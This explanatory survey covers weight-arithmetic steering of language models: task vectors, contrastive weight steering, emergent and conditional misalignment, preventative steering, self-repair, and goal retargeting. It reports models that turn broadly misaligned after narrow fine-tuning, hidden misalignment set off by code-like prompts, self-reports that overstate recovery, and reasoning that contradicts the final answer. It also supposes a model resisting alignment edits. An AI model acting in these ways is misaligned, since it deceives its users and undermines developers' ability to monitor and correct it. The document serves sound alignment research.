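To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the team fine-tuned a copy on highly toxic online comments and subtracted its task vector from the original. They scored 1,000 outputs from each model for toxicity and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

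| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Training the model to be worse at predicting toxic comments removed the toxicity only by ruining its ability to predict any text. Subtraction also beat fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, but by a small margin, with 8 toxic outputs against 18.

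The same method can remove an ability. In the largest tested version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on eight image tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

Task vectors can also be combined. Adding the vectors for two image tasks gave a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and adding the vectors for all eight tasks gave 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks are usually almost at right angles, which probably limits how much they interfere. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that the activations of a model with two task vectors are close to the sum of the activations of two models with one vector each. *Personality Vector* (2025) applies the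 method to character. For example, to make a model that role-plays as Beethoven more extroverted, it adds a vector for extroversion to the vector for role-playing.

Ilharco and colleagues also tried analogies between tasks. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, they took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added one from training on plain Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on plain Amazon text. In the smallest model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. The subtraction cancels what the two plain-text vectors share, leaving mostly what distinguishes Yelp from Amazon.

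### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

If the examples of sycophancy are also short, a task vector will contain brevity as well as sycophancy, and subtracting it will make the model more long-winded. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2026) deal with this by training a second model to show the opposite behaviour, a method they call contrastive weight steering.

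They first ask a model simple questions under a system prompt that requests a trait, and then under one that requests its opposite. They remove the system prompts and use LoRA to fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the behaviour direction is

w = θ₊ − θ₋,

and the edited model has the weights θ + αw. A positive α adds the trait and a negative α removes it.

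Since θ₊ = θ₀ + τ₊ and θ₋ = θ₀ + τ₋, the direction w is also τ₊ − τ₋, the difference between two task vectors, so any change that both fine-tunes make cancels. In this example with three weights, both fine-tunes raise the first weight by 0.5 because both sets of answers are short. The second weight controls sycophancy. The third changes only because the sycophantic answers happen to contain more exclamation marks.

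| Model or vector | Brevity | Sycophancy | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, θ₀ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy, θ₊ | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy, θ₋ | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Direction, w = θ₊ − θ₋ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Original minus task vector, θ₀ − τ₊ | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Original minus direction, θ₀ − w | 2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Subtracting the ordinary task vector changes how brief the model is, but subtracting w does not. Both edits change the exclamation marks, because contrasting the two fine-tunes removes only the changes they share. In a real model, no single weight represents brevity or sycophancy, but the subtraction works the same way when a change is spread over millions of weights.

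Like other weight arithmetic, this edit depends on fine-tuning data, which in this case the model wrote on request. The direction therefore captures how the model behaves when told to be sycophantic, which may differ from the sycophancy users see in practice.

In a post about the paper, Fierro and Roger suggest that the method works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the effects are roughly linear. For any measure of behaviour f, such as the score a model gives to a sycophantic answer, this means

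f(θ + αw) ≈ f(θ) + α∇f(θ)·w,

where ∇f(θ) lists how sensitive f is to each weight. Doubling α should then double the effect, as long as the total change stays small. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

### Weight steering and persona vectors

Fierro and Roger compared their method with activation steering using persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both methods start from a model's answers with and without a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a persona vector as the usual difference of average activations, taken at one layer over all the tokens in the answers. The main difference is that the persona vector method averages activations, while Fierro and Roger's method trains on the text of the answers.

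A persona vector pushes every input in the same way, but *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering and weight edits can differ even when the steering depends on the activations. Using single numbers in place of vectors, suppose one prompt brings 3 into a transformer block and the block adds 1, while another brings in 1 and the block adds 3. Steering after the block acts only on the total, which is 4 both times, so it has to treat the two prompts alike. A weight edit that halves what the block adds gives 3.5 for the first prompt and 2.5 for the second. But steering can also change the number that came in, which editing the block can't do. In the paper's experiments, training both together worked better than training either alone.

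Fierro and Roger tested sycophancy with questions that differed more from the training examples than the questions in earlier work on activation steering did. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model said and not only its tone. Changing what the model says matters more, because a model can stop flattering and still endorse a false claim.

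In another test, models had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The user always suggests an answer, which is always right in training and always wrong in the test. During training, a model can therefore learn either to do the calculation or to copy the user. If the user asks about 12 and 18 and suggests 4, a model that has learned to copy will say 4 instead of 6. Subtracting a sycophancy direction after this training again worked better than activation steering. It only partly corrected the sycophancy, but it kept the gains in arithmetic.

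Fierro and Roger also steered models towards being "evil" and gave them multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. When the models had to answer immediately, weight steering carried over to these questions better than activation steering did.

When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, activation steering produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer. A model might argue for returning a lost wallet and then choose to keep it. This is a failure of behavioural consistency, and it makes the written reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring the model. One possible cause is that a constant push at every token can change the answer regardless of what the reasoning concluded. The exact format of the questions also mattered a surprising amount, and the result covers only one trait and one kind of activation steering. A model can also be consistent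 and still behave badly, for example by arguing for theft and then choosing it.

The last comparison tested whether steering could restore refusals. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, teaches a model to answer every question, so it may also answer harmful questions worded like mathematics problems. Fierro and Roger tried to restore refusals using only a narrow set of extremely harmful requests. Weight steering worked, but activation steering based on the same requests did not. Mixing the refusals into the mathematics training also generalised surprisingly far. A developer who still controls the training may therefore not need weight steering, which is more useful for repairing an already trained model.

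The choice of activation baseline limits what these comparisons show. Part of the advantage of weight steering may come from training on the examples rather than from changing the weights, since Xu and colleagues got much stronger steering from trained vectors than from differences of averages. Other activation methods don't necessarily steer better, though. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reused vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, which had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B.

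### How far a behaviour direction can go

Fierro and Roger report that weight steering could change behaviour outside the training distribution more than activation steering could before general ability began to fall. But they measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, which could miss damage to a model's writing or to its behaviour in long conversations.

An independent test shows how suddenly side effects can appear. For each of several categories of harmful request, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, trained one copy of each model to refuse the requests and another to comply, then added the difference between the copies' weights to the original model. The table gives the share of requests that Gemma 3 4B refused in two categories when the difference was added at different strengths.

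| Strength, α | Crime: harmful | Crime: harmless | Health: harmful | Health: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 34.8% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 59.4% | 1.0% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 83.6% | 2.2% | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 96.0% | 7.8% | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| 2.0 | 99.2% | 42.0% | 99.0% | 89.2% |

On health requests, the edited model distinguishes harmful from harmless ones reasonably well up to an edit strength of 1.0. At 1.5 it refuses two in five harmless requests, and at 2.0 it refuses almost everything. The same jump in refusals happens at a higher strength for crime, so the safe range depends on the behaviour.

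Activation steering did worse on this model. With steering, the model refused 90.2% of harmful requests about crime but also 68.0% of harmless ones. This agrees with Fierro and Roger's results, though Kasliwal and colleagues chose the steering strength to give a high refusal rate, and the model might have refused fewer harmless requests at a weaker setting.

Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals alone also did badly. The model refused nearly every harmful request, but it also refused 57.0% of harmless requests in the crime category and 83.4% in health. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to the lack of examples of compliance to balance the refusals. But the weight-edited model also refuses most harmless health requests at an edit strength of 2.0, so the fine-tuning may simply have been too strong. A fairer comparison would scale down the fine-tuned model's task vector, as task arithmetic allows.

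The paper's own method restricts the change to a circuit, a set of MLP neurons that seem to cause refusals and hold under 5% of the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, a contrastive edit to all the MLP output matrices made the model refuse 86.0% of harmful requests about crime and 15.4% of harmless ones. Restricting the edit to the circuit changed these figures to 83.6% and 2.6%. The benefit is less clear on Gemma 3 4B. For sexual content, the model refused more harmful requests with the unrestricted edit at a strength of 1.0 than with the restricted one (83.0% against 74.2%), and hardly more harmless ones (3.6% against 3.2%). All of these results come from single training runs.

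General knowledge changed little after the restricted edits, with MMLU scores within 1.5 points of the originals on the two models tested. But one edit to Llama 3.1 8B lowered its instruction-following score from 73.9% to 65.4%, so testing only knowledge would have missed the main damage.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can also change its behaviour on tasks very different from those examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Contrastive weight steering relies on the same tendency to generalise, since it also trains on narrow examples to try to change a model's character broadly.

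Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, had the same effect as training it on insecure code. Training on good advice did not have this effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in models without safety training and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

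The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after training, and found a feature that represents a "toxic persona". Adding this feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This is causal evidence that the training partly strengthens a character the model could already represent, which would explain why examples about cars affect answers about money.

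The size of the effect varies with the training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. They also point out that researchers who rely on a single rate can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment.

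Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code.

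*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether the effect is robust. Narrow training could induce misalignment, but the result was sensitive to minor properties of the data. Realignment at first seemed almost immediate, mostly because the training answers differed in length.

A model's description of itself can also fail to match its behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on the right answers. They scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1, counting only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness. Training on the wrong answers raised average harmfulness to 0.71 and self-rated harmfulness to 0.62. After retraining, the self-rating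 fell to 0.14, but actual harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the largest model recovered well, but the smaller models' self-ratings improved much more than their behaviour did.

### Looking for an "evil" direction in the weights

If misalignment can stay hidden until a particular prompt reveals it, a test that doesn't depend on prompts would be valuable. Fierro and Roger propose comparing the weight change from a fine-tune, τ, with an "evil" direction w built by contrastive weight steering:

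cos(τ, w) = (τ·w) / (‖τ‖‖w‖)

A value near 0 means the two changes are unrelated, and a higher value means the fine-tune has moved the model towards "evil". With a few exceptions, this number separated fine-tunes on data known to cause emergent misalignment from fine-tunes on control data. Nobody had to find a prompt that made the model misbehave. The paper calls the evidence preliminary and notes that a single, possibly unreliable number gives a developer little to act on. Models with conditional misalignment would be a harder and more useful test.

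The choice of direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the gradient at the original weights, the direction in which a tiny change would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. The weight changes that produced misaligned models had cosines of about 0.003 with this gradient, lower than the cosine for a first training step on harmless conversation. Fierro and Roger's direction comes from completed fine-tunes, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that an obvious measure in weight space can fail.

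Monitoring activations is the main alternative. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked how far fine-tuning moved four models along seven directions related to alignment. Across 468 saved versions of the models, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. On another dataset, harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations a long way, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning.

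A deeper problem, according to Fierro and Roger, is that the direction may capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognise, because people choose the examples that define "evil". Steering against it could remove obvious malice but leave subtler misalignment in place. The method would also miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a character that training has strengthened. Fierro and Roger think most serious forms of misalignment will leave a trace in the weights before AI systems become widely superintelligent, but this is their judgement rather than a result.

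### Steering a model while it trains

A developer can also try to stop a trait from entering the weights during fine-tuning. Preventative steering adds a persona vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning, then removes it afterwards. If a sycophancy vector, for example, already makes the model sycophantic enough to fit the training examples, gradient descent is less likely to change the weights in that direction. Fierro and Roger did not test this method, though they note that earlier work sometimes found it more effective than steering after fine-tuning.

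Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative steering on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination (inventing facts). Without steering, the fine-tuned models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they were trained on. The table shows the scores with the strongest steering, and how often harmful requests from the safety test HarmBench succeeded after training on the hallucination data.

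| Model | Sycophancy, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering only partly prevented either trait, and it affected refusals far more than hallucination. Much of the effect on refusals may be repair, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened them. Steering against sycophancy had smaller side effects, but they were worse for safety. On the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest, the test of refusals, rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and the coherence of the text hardly changed in any of these experiments, so the usual checks would have missed the effect on safety. Each result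 comes from a single run.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, do something similar with weights. They train a LoRA update, Δ_bad, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and train a second update, Δ_task, on data that contains both the wanted behaviour and the unwanted trait. During this training the model's weights are

θ₀ + Δ_bad + Δ_task,

and afterwards the developers remove Δ_bad. This is the subtraction of task arithmetic with one difference: Δ_task has developed alongside Δ_bad, so it has less need to contain the trait itself.

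Riché and colleagues compared this method with preventative steering and three others in nine experiments. In one, they trained a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, with the aim of teaching it French without making it misaligned. On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but preserved less of the wanted behaviour than preventative steering did. A version that learns when to weaken the adapter preserved about as much wanted behaviour as preventative steering and suppressed unwanted traits more. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

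One rival method, inoculation prompting, asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model doesn't learn to show it unasked. This depends on the model being able and willing to follow the prompt. The adapters suppressed hate speech, but inoculation prompting didn't, because the model refused the request during training. Inoculation prompting can also leave triggers for the behaviour. Riché and colleagues, like Dubiński and colleagues, found that prompts resembling the training prompt could bring it back, even prompts that asked for the opposite. The basic adapter left fewer and much weaker triggers, but the versions that preserved more of the wanted behaviour left more than the basic one did.

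## How the rest of the network responds, and whether edits last

Editing some of a network's weights leaves the others unchanged, but later layers take the edited part's output as input, so their outputs change too, sometimes in a way that cancels part of the edit. The clearest cases come from experiments in which researchers disable one component and later ones partly restore the model's output, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair can hide how much a component matters, and it raises the question of whether a model could undo an alignment edit. Further training can undo an edit by changing the weights again.

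### Disabling one layer

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit (the score) of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers disable the layer, here by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt.

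For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because disabling a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less when the disabled layer was no longer raising it. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

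Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without it, so there must be another cause.

### Why disabling a component can understate its importance

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

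self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit for "Paris":

| Contribution to the logit for "Paris" | Head A working | Head A disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A late MLP layer | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 4.5 | 4.5 |
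| Rescaling | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.1 |

Head A directly contributes 2.0 to the logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.9, so self-repair is −0.9 − (−2.0) = 1.1. A researcher who measured head A's direct contribution by disabling it would miss more than half of it.

The rescaling row comes from normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final activation vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. In the table, this raises a sum of 5.0 by 2%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Much of the MLP response came from a few neurons, which differed between prompts.

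Self-repair was also incomplete and very uneven. The model might compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all for losing the same head on the next. On some tokens the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Head B and the MLP layer reduce the damage in different ways. Head B takes over work that head A was doing. The MLP layer was already cancelling part of head A's output, so head A had less net influence than its direct effect suggests. Removing a behaviour that head A produces may therefore require editing head B as well. If an editor instead tries to strengthen the behaviour through head A, the MLP layer may cancel part of the increase.

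### Corrections in an undisturbed network

Later layers also offset earlier ones in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's contribution often pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the team doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's contribution pointed more strongly against it.

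The next layer corrects only some changes. For a small change Δ along certain directions, it adds roughly λΔ, which leaves (1 + λ)Δ in the residual stream. This cancels the change if λ is −1 and enlarges it by 50% if λ is 0.5. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the strongest parts of a layer's output had λ values clustered around −1 and 0.5. Two edits of the same size could therefore have very different effects, depending on their direction.

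These experiments changed activations, but later layers process an altered vector the same way whether steering or a weight edit produced it. ROME partly accounts for this response because it runs the later layers while searching for the new value. An edit based only on a probe, or on the singular directions of one matrix, doesn't account for it. Self-repair doesn't build up over time after an edit, since the other weights stay fixed.

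Severe damage to the weights can overwhelm any compensation. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes a copy of Qwen3.5 27B in which the researchers overwrote eight rows of one MLP output matrix with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual variation. The copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems. Normalisation may have made the damage worse, because large noise lengthens the final vector, and normalising that vector shrinks everything else in it. An undamaged copy of the model, with tools for inspecting and testing the damaged one, then located the fault and made a second weight edit, writing new values into the matrix, which raised the score to 33.0%.

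### Recovering from steering in mid-answer

A model can also recover by correcting itself as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one example, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions and asked it how to calculate a probability. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on.

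Llama 3.3 70B restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and 3.8% of all its answers improved as a result. The four smaller models recovered successfully in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss answers that drifted back to the subject without one.

To test whether the restarts required the model to detect the steering, the team gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted more often (7.0% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model), and about 95% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about 50%. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart.

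It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In a separate comparison, steered text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no on-topic text before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage. Text written after the model corrected itself scored 54.5. Some internal process may be counteracting the steering, or a phrase such as "I made a mistake" may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary passage does.

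A model could recover similarly from a crude permanent edit, since adding a constant vector at every position is equivalent to editing a bias. But McKenzie and colleagues chose steering strengths that made the model's first attempts bad. A successful alignment edit would leave fewer obvious mistakes for the model to detect in its own text.

### Detecting steering without resisting it

Some models can report steering before it has affected their text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

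The ability to detect an injection seems to come from later training rather than from learning to predict text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The version trained as an assistant gave no false alarms but detected only some injections. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared after preference training with DPO, not after supervised fine-tuning. Training against refusals or removing them can also change what a model reports. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection at one steering strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

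However, a model that detects steering doesn't necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of them. The paper also steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the wrong answers more often than they had before the detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, while the retrained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

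The detectors also worked only on vectors pointing in roughly the same direction as those used in training, so they might miss a weight edit, whose effect on the activations usually varies with the input. None of these studies tested whether a model could detect a permanent change to its weights.

### Whether edits survive further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. Cheng and colleagues tested how this affects fact edits, using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the success rate of 10,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense reasoning questions unrelated to the edited facts.

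| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 25.8% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning made most edits less reliable, but the size of the effect varied greatly. Fine-tuning all the weights did little harm to MEMIT's edits in GPT-2 XL but ruined most of those in Llama 2. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent with each other, so small differences mean little.

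AlphaEdit's edits usually decayed more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit writes to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, which protects old facts from the edit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this also lets later training overwrite the edit without increasing error on the training data.

Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed many edits. Fine-tuning only the other layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model. An edit can fail even when the edited weights haven't changed, because earlier layers produce the key k that the edit acts on. A rank-one edit adds u(v·k) to the output, so if v is (1, 0) and training moves k from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the edit has only 60% of its original effect. Changes to later layers can also alter how those layers use the edited output.

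This fragility is useful to someone who wants to remove a malicious edit but a problem for a developer who relies on an edit for safety. Many edits survived fine-tuning, so it is not a dependable way to remove them either.

### Whether fine-tuned changes last longer

Facts from a model's original training seem to survive fine-tuning better than edited ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) edited GPT-2 XL with ROME and MEMIT and then fine-tuned it on four tasks. Editing reduced the share of original facts the model retained from 100% to about 80%, and it stayed near that level after each fine-tuning task. The edited facts were less durable. However, original knowledge comes from long training on varied text, so this doesn't show that a fact learned through brief fine-tuning would last equally well.

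Changes made by fine-tuning can fade. In *Steering Awareness*, training Qwen 2.5 32B to detect steering raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even with no steering, so the new training had weakened refusals that earlier training had taught. But the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues studied could survive later training on harmless examples. A fair comparison of editing and training would implant the same facts in one model by editing and in another by training on varied documents, then give both models the same further training.

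Merging and quantisation also change the weights. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging. Averaging an edited matrix W + Δ with the original W gives W + Δ/2, which halves the edit. Whether the answer changes back depends on how strong the edit was.

Quantisation rounds weights to store them at lower precision. Suppose the rounding step is 0.01 and an edit adds 0.003 to every weight. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, about 30% of them will round to a value 0.01 higher than they would have without the edit, and the rest will round to the same value. The average change is still 0.003, so in this example rounding makes the edit noisier but doesn't erase it. This arithmetic can't predict how well a real edit would survive, because errors in one layer affect the layers after it.

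### By-product or resistance

Self-repair may be a by-product of ordinary training. Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer improves the current guess at the next token. On this view, an early head that completes a task also removes the signal that the task still needs doing. If a researcher disables that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. One experiment supports this: when researchers gave certain backup heads the activations that earlier heads normally receive, the backup heads did the earlier heads' job. But some common types of head don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can't apply to every type.

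Another conjecture, from McGrath and colleagues, is that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, which would favour networks that can work without it. Either mechanism would produce redundancy without any tendency to protect particular goals.

More worryingly, a model might restore its original behaviour because an edit conflicts with its goals. An edit meant to make such a model more honest could then fail even if it targeted the right components. Recovery from irrelevant steering is weak evidence that models do this, since training already rewards them for answering the question.

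Most of the evidence favours the by-product account. Normalisation causes some self-repair automatically, and the rest is too erratic to look like the defence of a goal. Patrawala and colleagues found that corrections between neighbouring layers were absent after 5% of OLMo 7B's original training and had begun to appear by 21%, long before anyone trained it as an assistant. The decay of edits under fine-tuning isn't evidence of resistance either, because the new training itself changes the weights.

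These results don't rule out resistance in a more capable model. A direct test would compare edits that disturb the activations equally, some in line with the model's trained goals and others against them. If self-repair is a by-product, recovery should depend on the size and direction of the disturbance, and on how unusual it is. A model that resists should recover more from edits that oppose its goals, even when the edits match in those properties. McKenzie and colleagues consider steering towards harmful or honest behaviour the critical case for alignment, but did not test it.

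## The proposal to align an AI by rewriting its goal

An AI with accurate beliefs can still pursue a harmful goal, and *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* argues that editing facts alone is not an adequate way to align one. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed finding the AI's goal inside the network and replacing it, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Many alignment schemes are complicated, and their proponents often say they would work better with better interpretability tools, which reveal what a network is computing. Wentworth argues that developers with good enough tools could skip the complicated schemes and set the goal directly.

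The proposal assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that systems learning about the same world arrive at similar concepts. If the hypothesis holds, an AI should have an internal concept close to something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general search process, which takes a goal as input and returns a plan for reaching it. Developers would find the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal.

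Rewriting an AI's goal would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its developers chose, but not outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that is safe to pursue. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to build the target from the AI's own concepts and repeat the edit throughout training, so that a misaligned AI doesn't emerge before they edit it.

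### A planner with a goal slot

A simple route planner shows what the edit would involve. Suppose a road has places numbered 0 to 10 and the planner starts at 5. Its goal slot contains 10, the location of a bank, and an editor changes this to 2, the location of a hospital. The planner uses A*, a standard search algorithm, which gives each place n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is a heuristic, an estimate of the steps remaining. The planner always examines the place with the lowest score next. If it calculates h from the goal slot, the edit works. But if the goal never changed during training, the planner may have learned an h that always measures the distance to the bank.

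| Planner | Places examined, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 |
| New goal, heuristic recalculated | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 |
| New goal, old heuristic | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 4, 3, 2 | 9 |

With the old heuristic, the planner searches all the way to the bank before it tries the other direction. If it could examine only six places, it would not find the hospital, even though its goal slot was correct.

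Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion below Wentworth's essay that changing a model's goal isn't enough if the heuristics it uses to generate plans are specific to the old goal. No model has enough computing power to compare every possible plan, so most of the work is in generating a few good candidates.

Wentworth replied that a planner can generate heuristics for a new goal by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives the straight-line distance to any destination. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he argues that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person planning either a shopping trip or a holiday can start by looking for a gap in the calendar.

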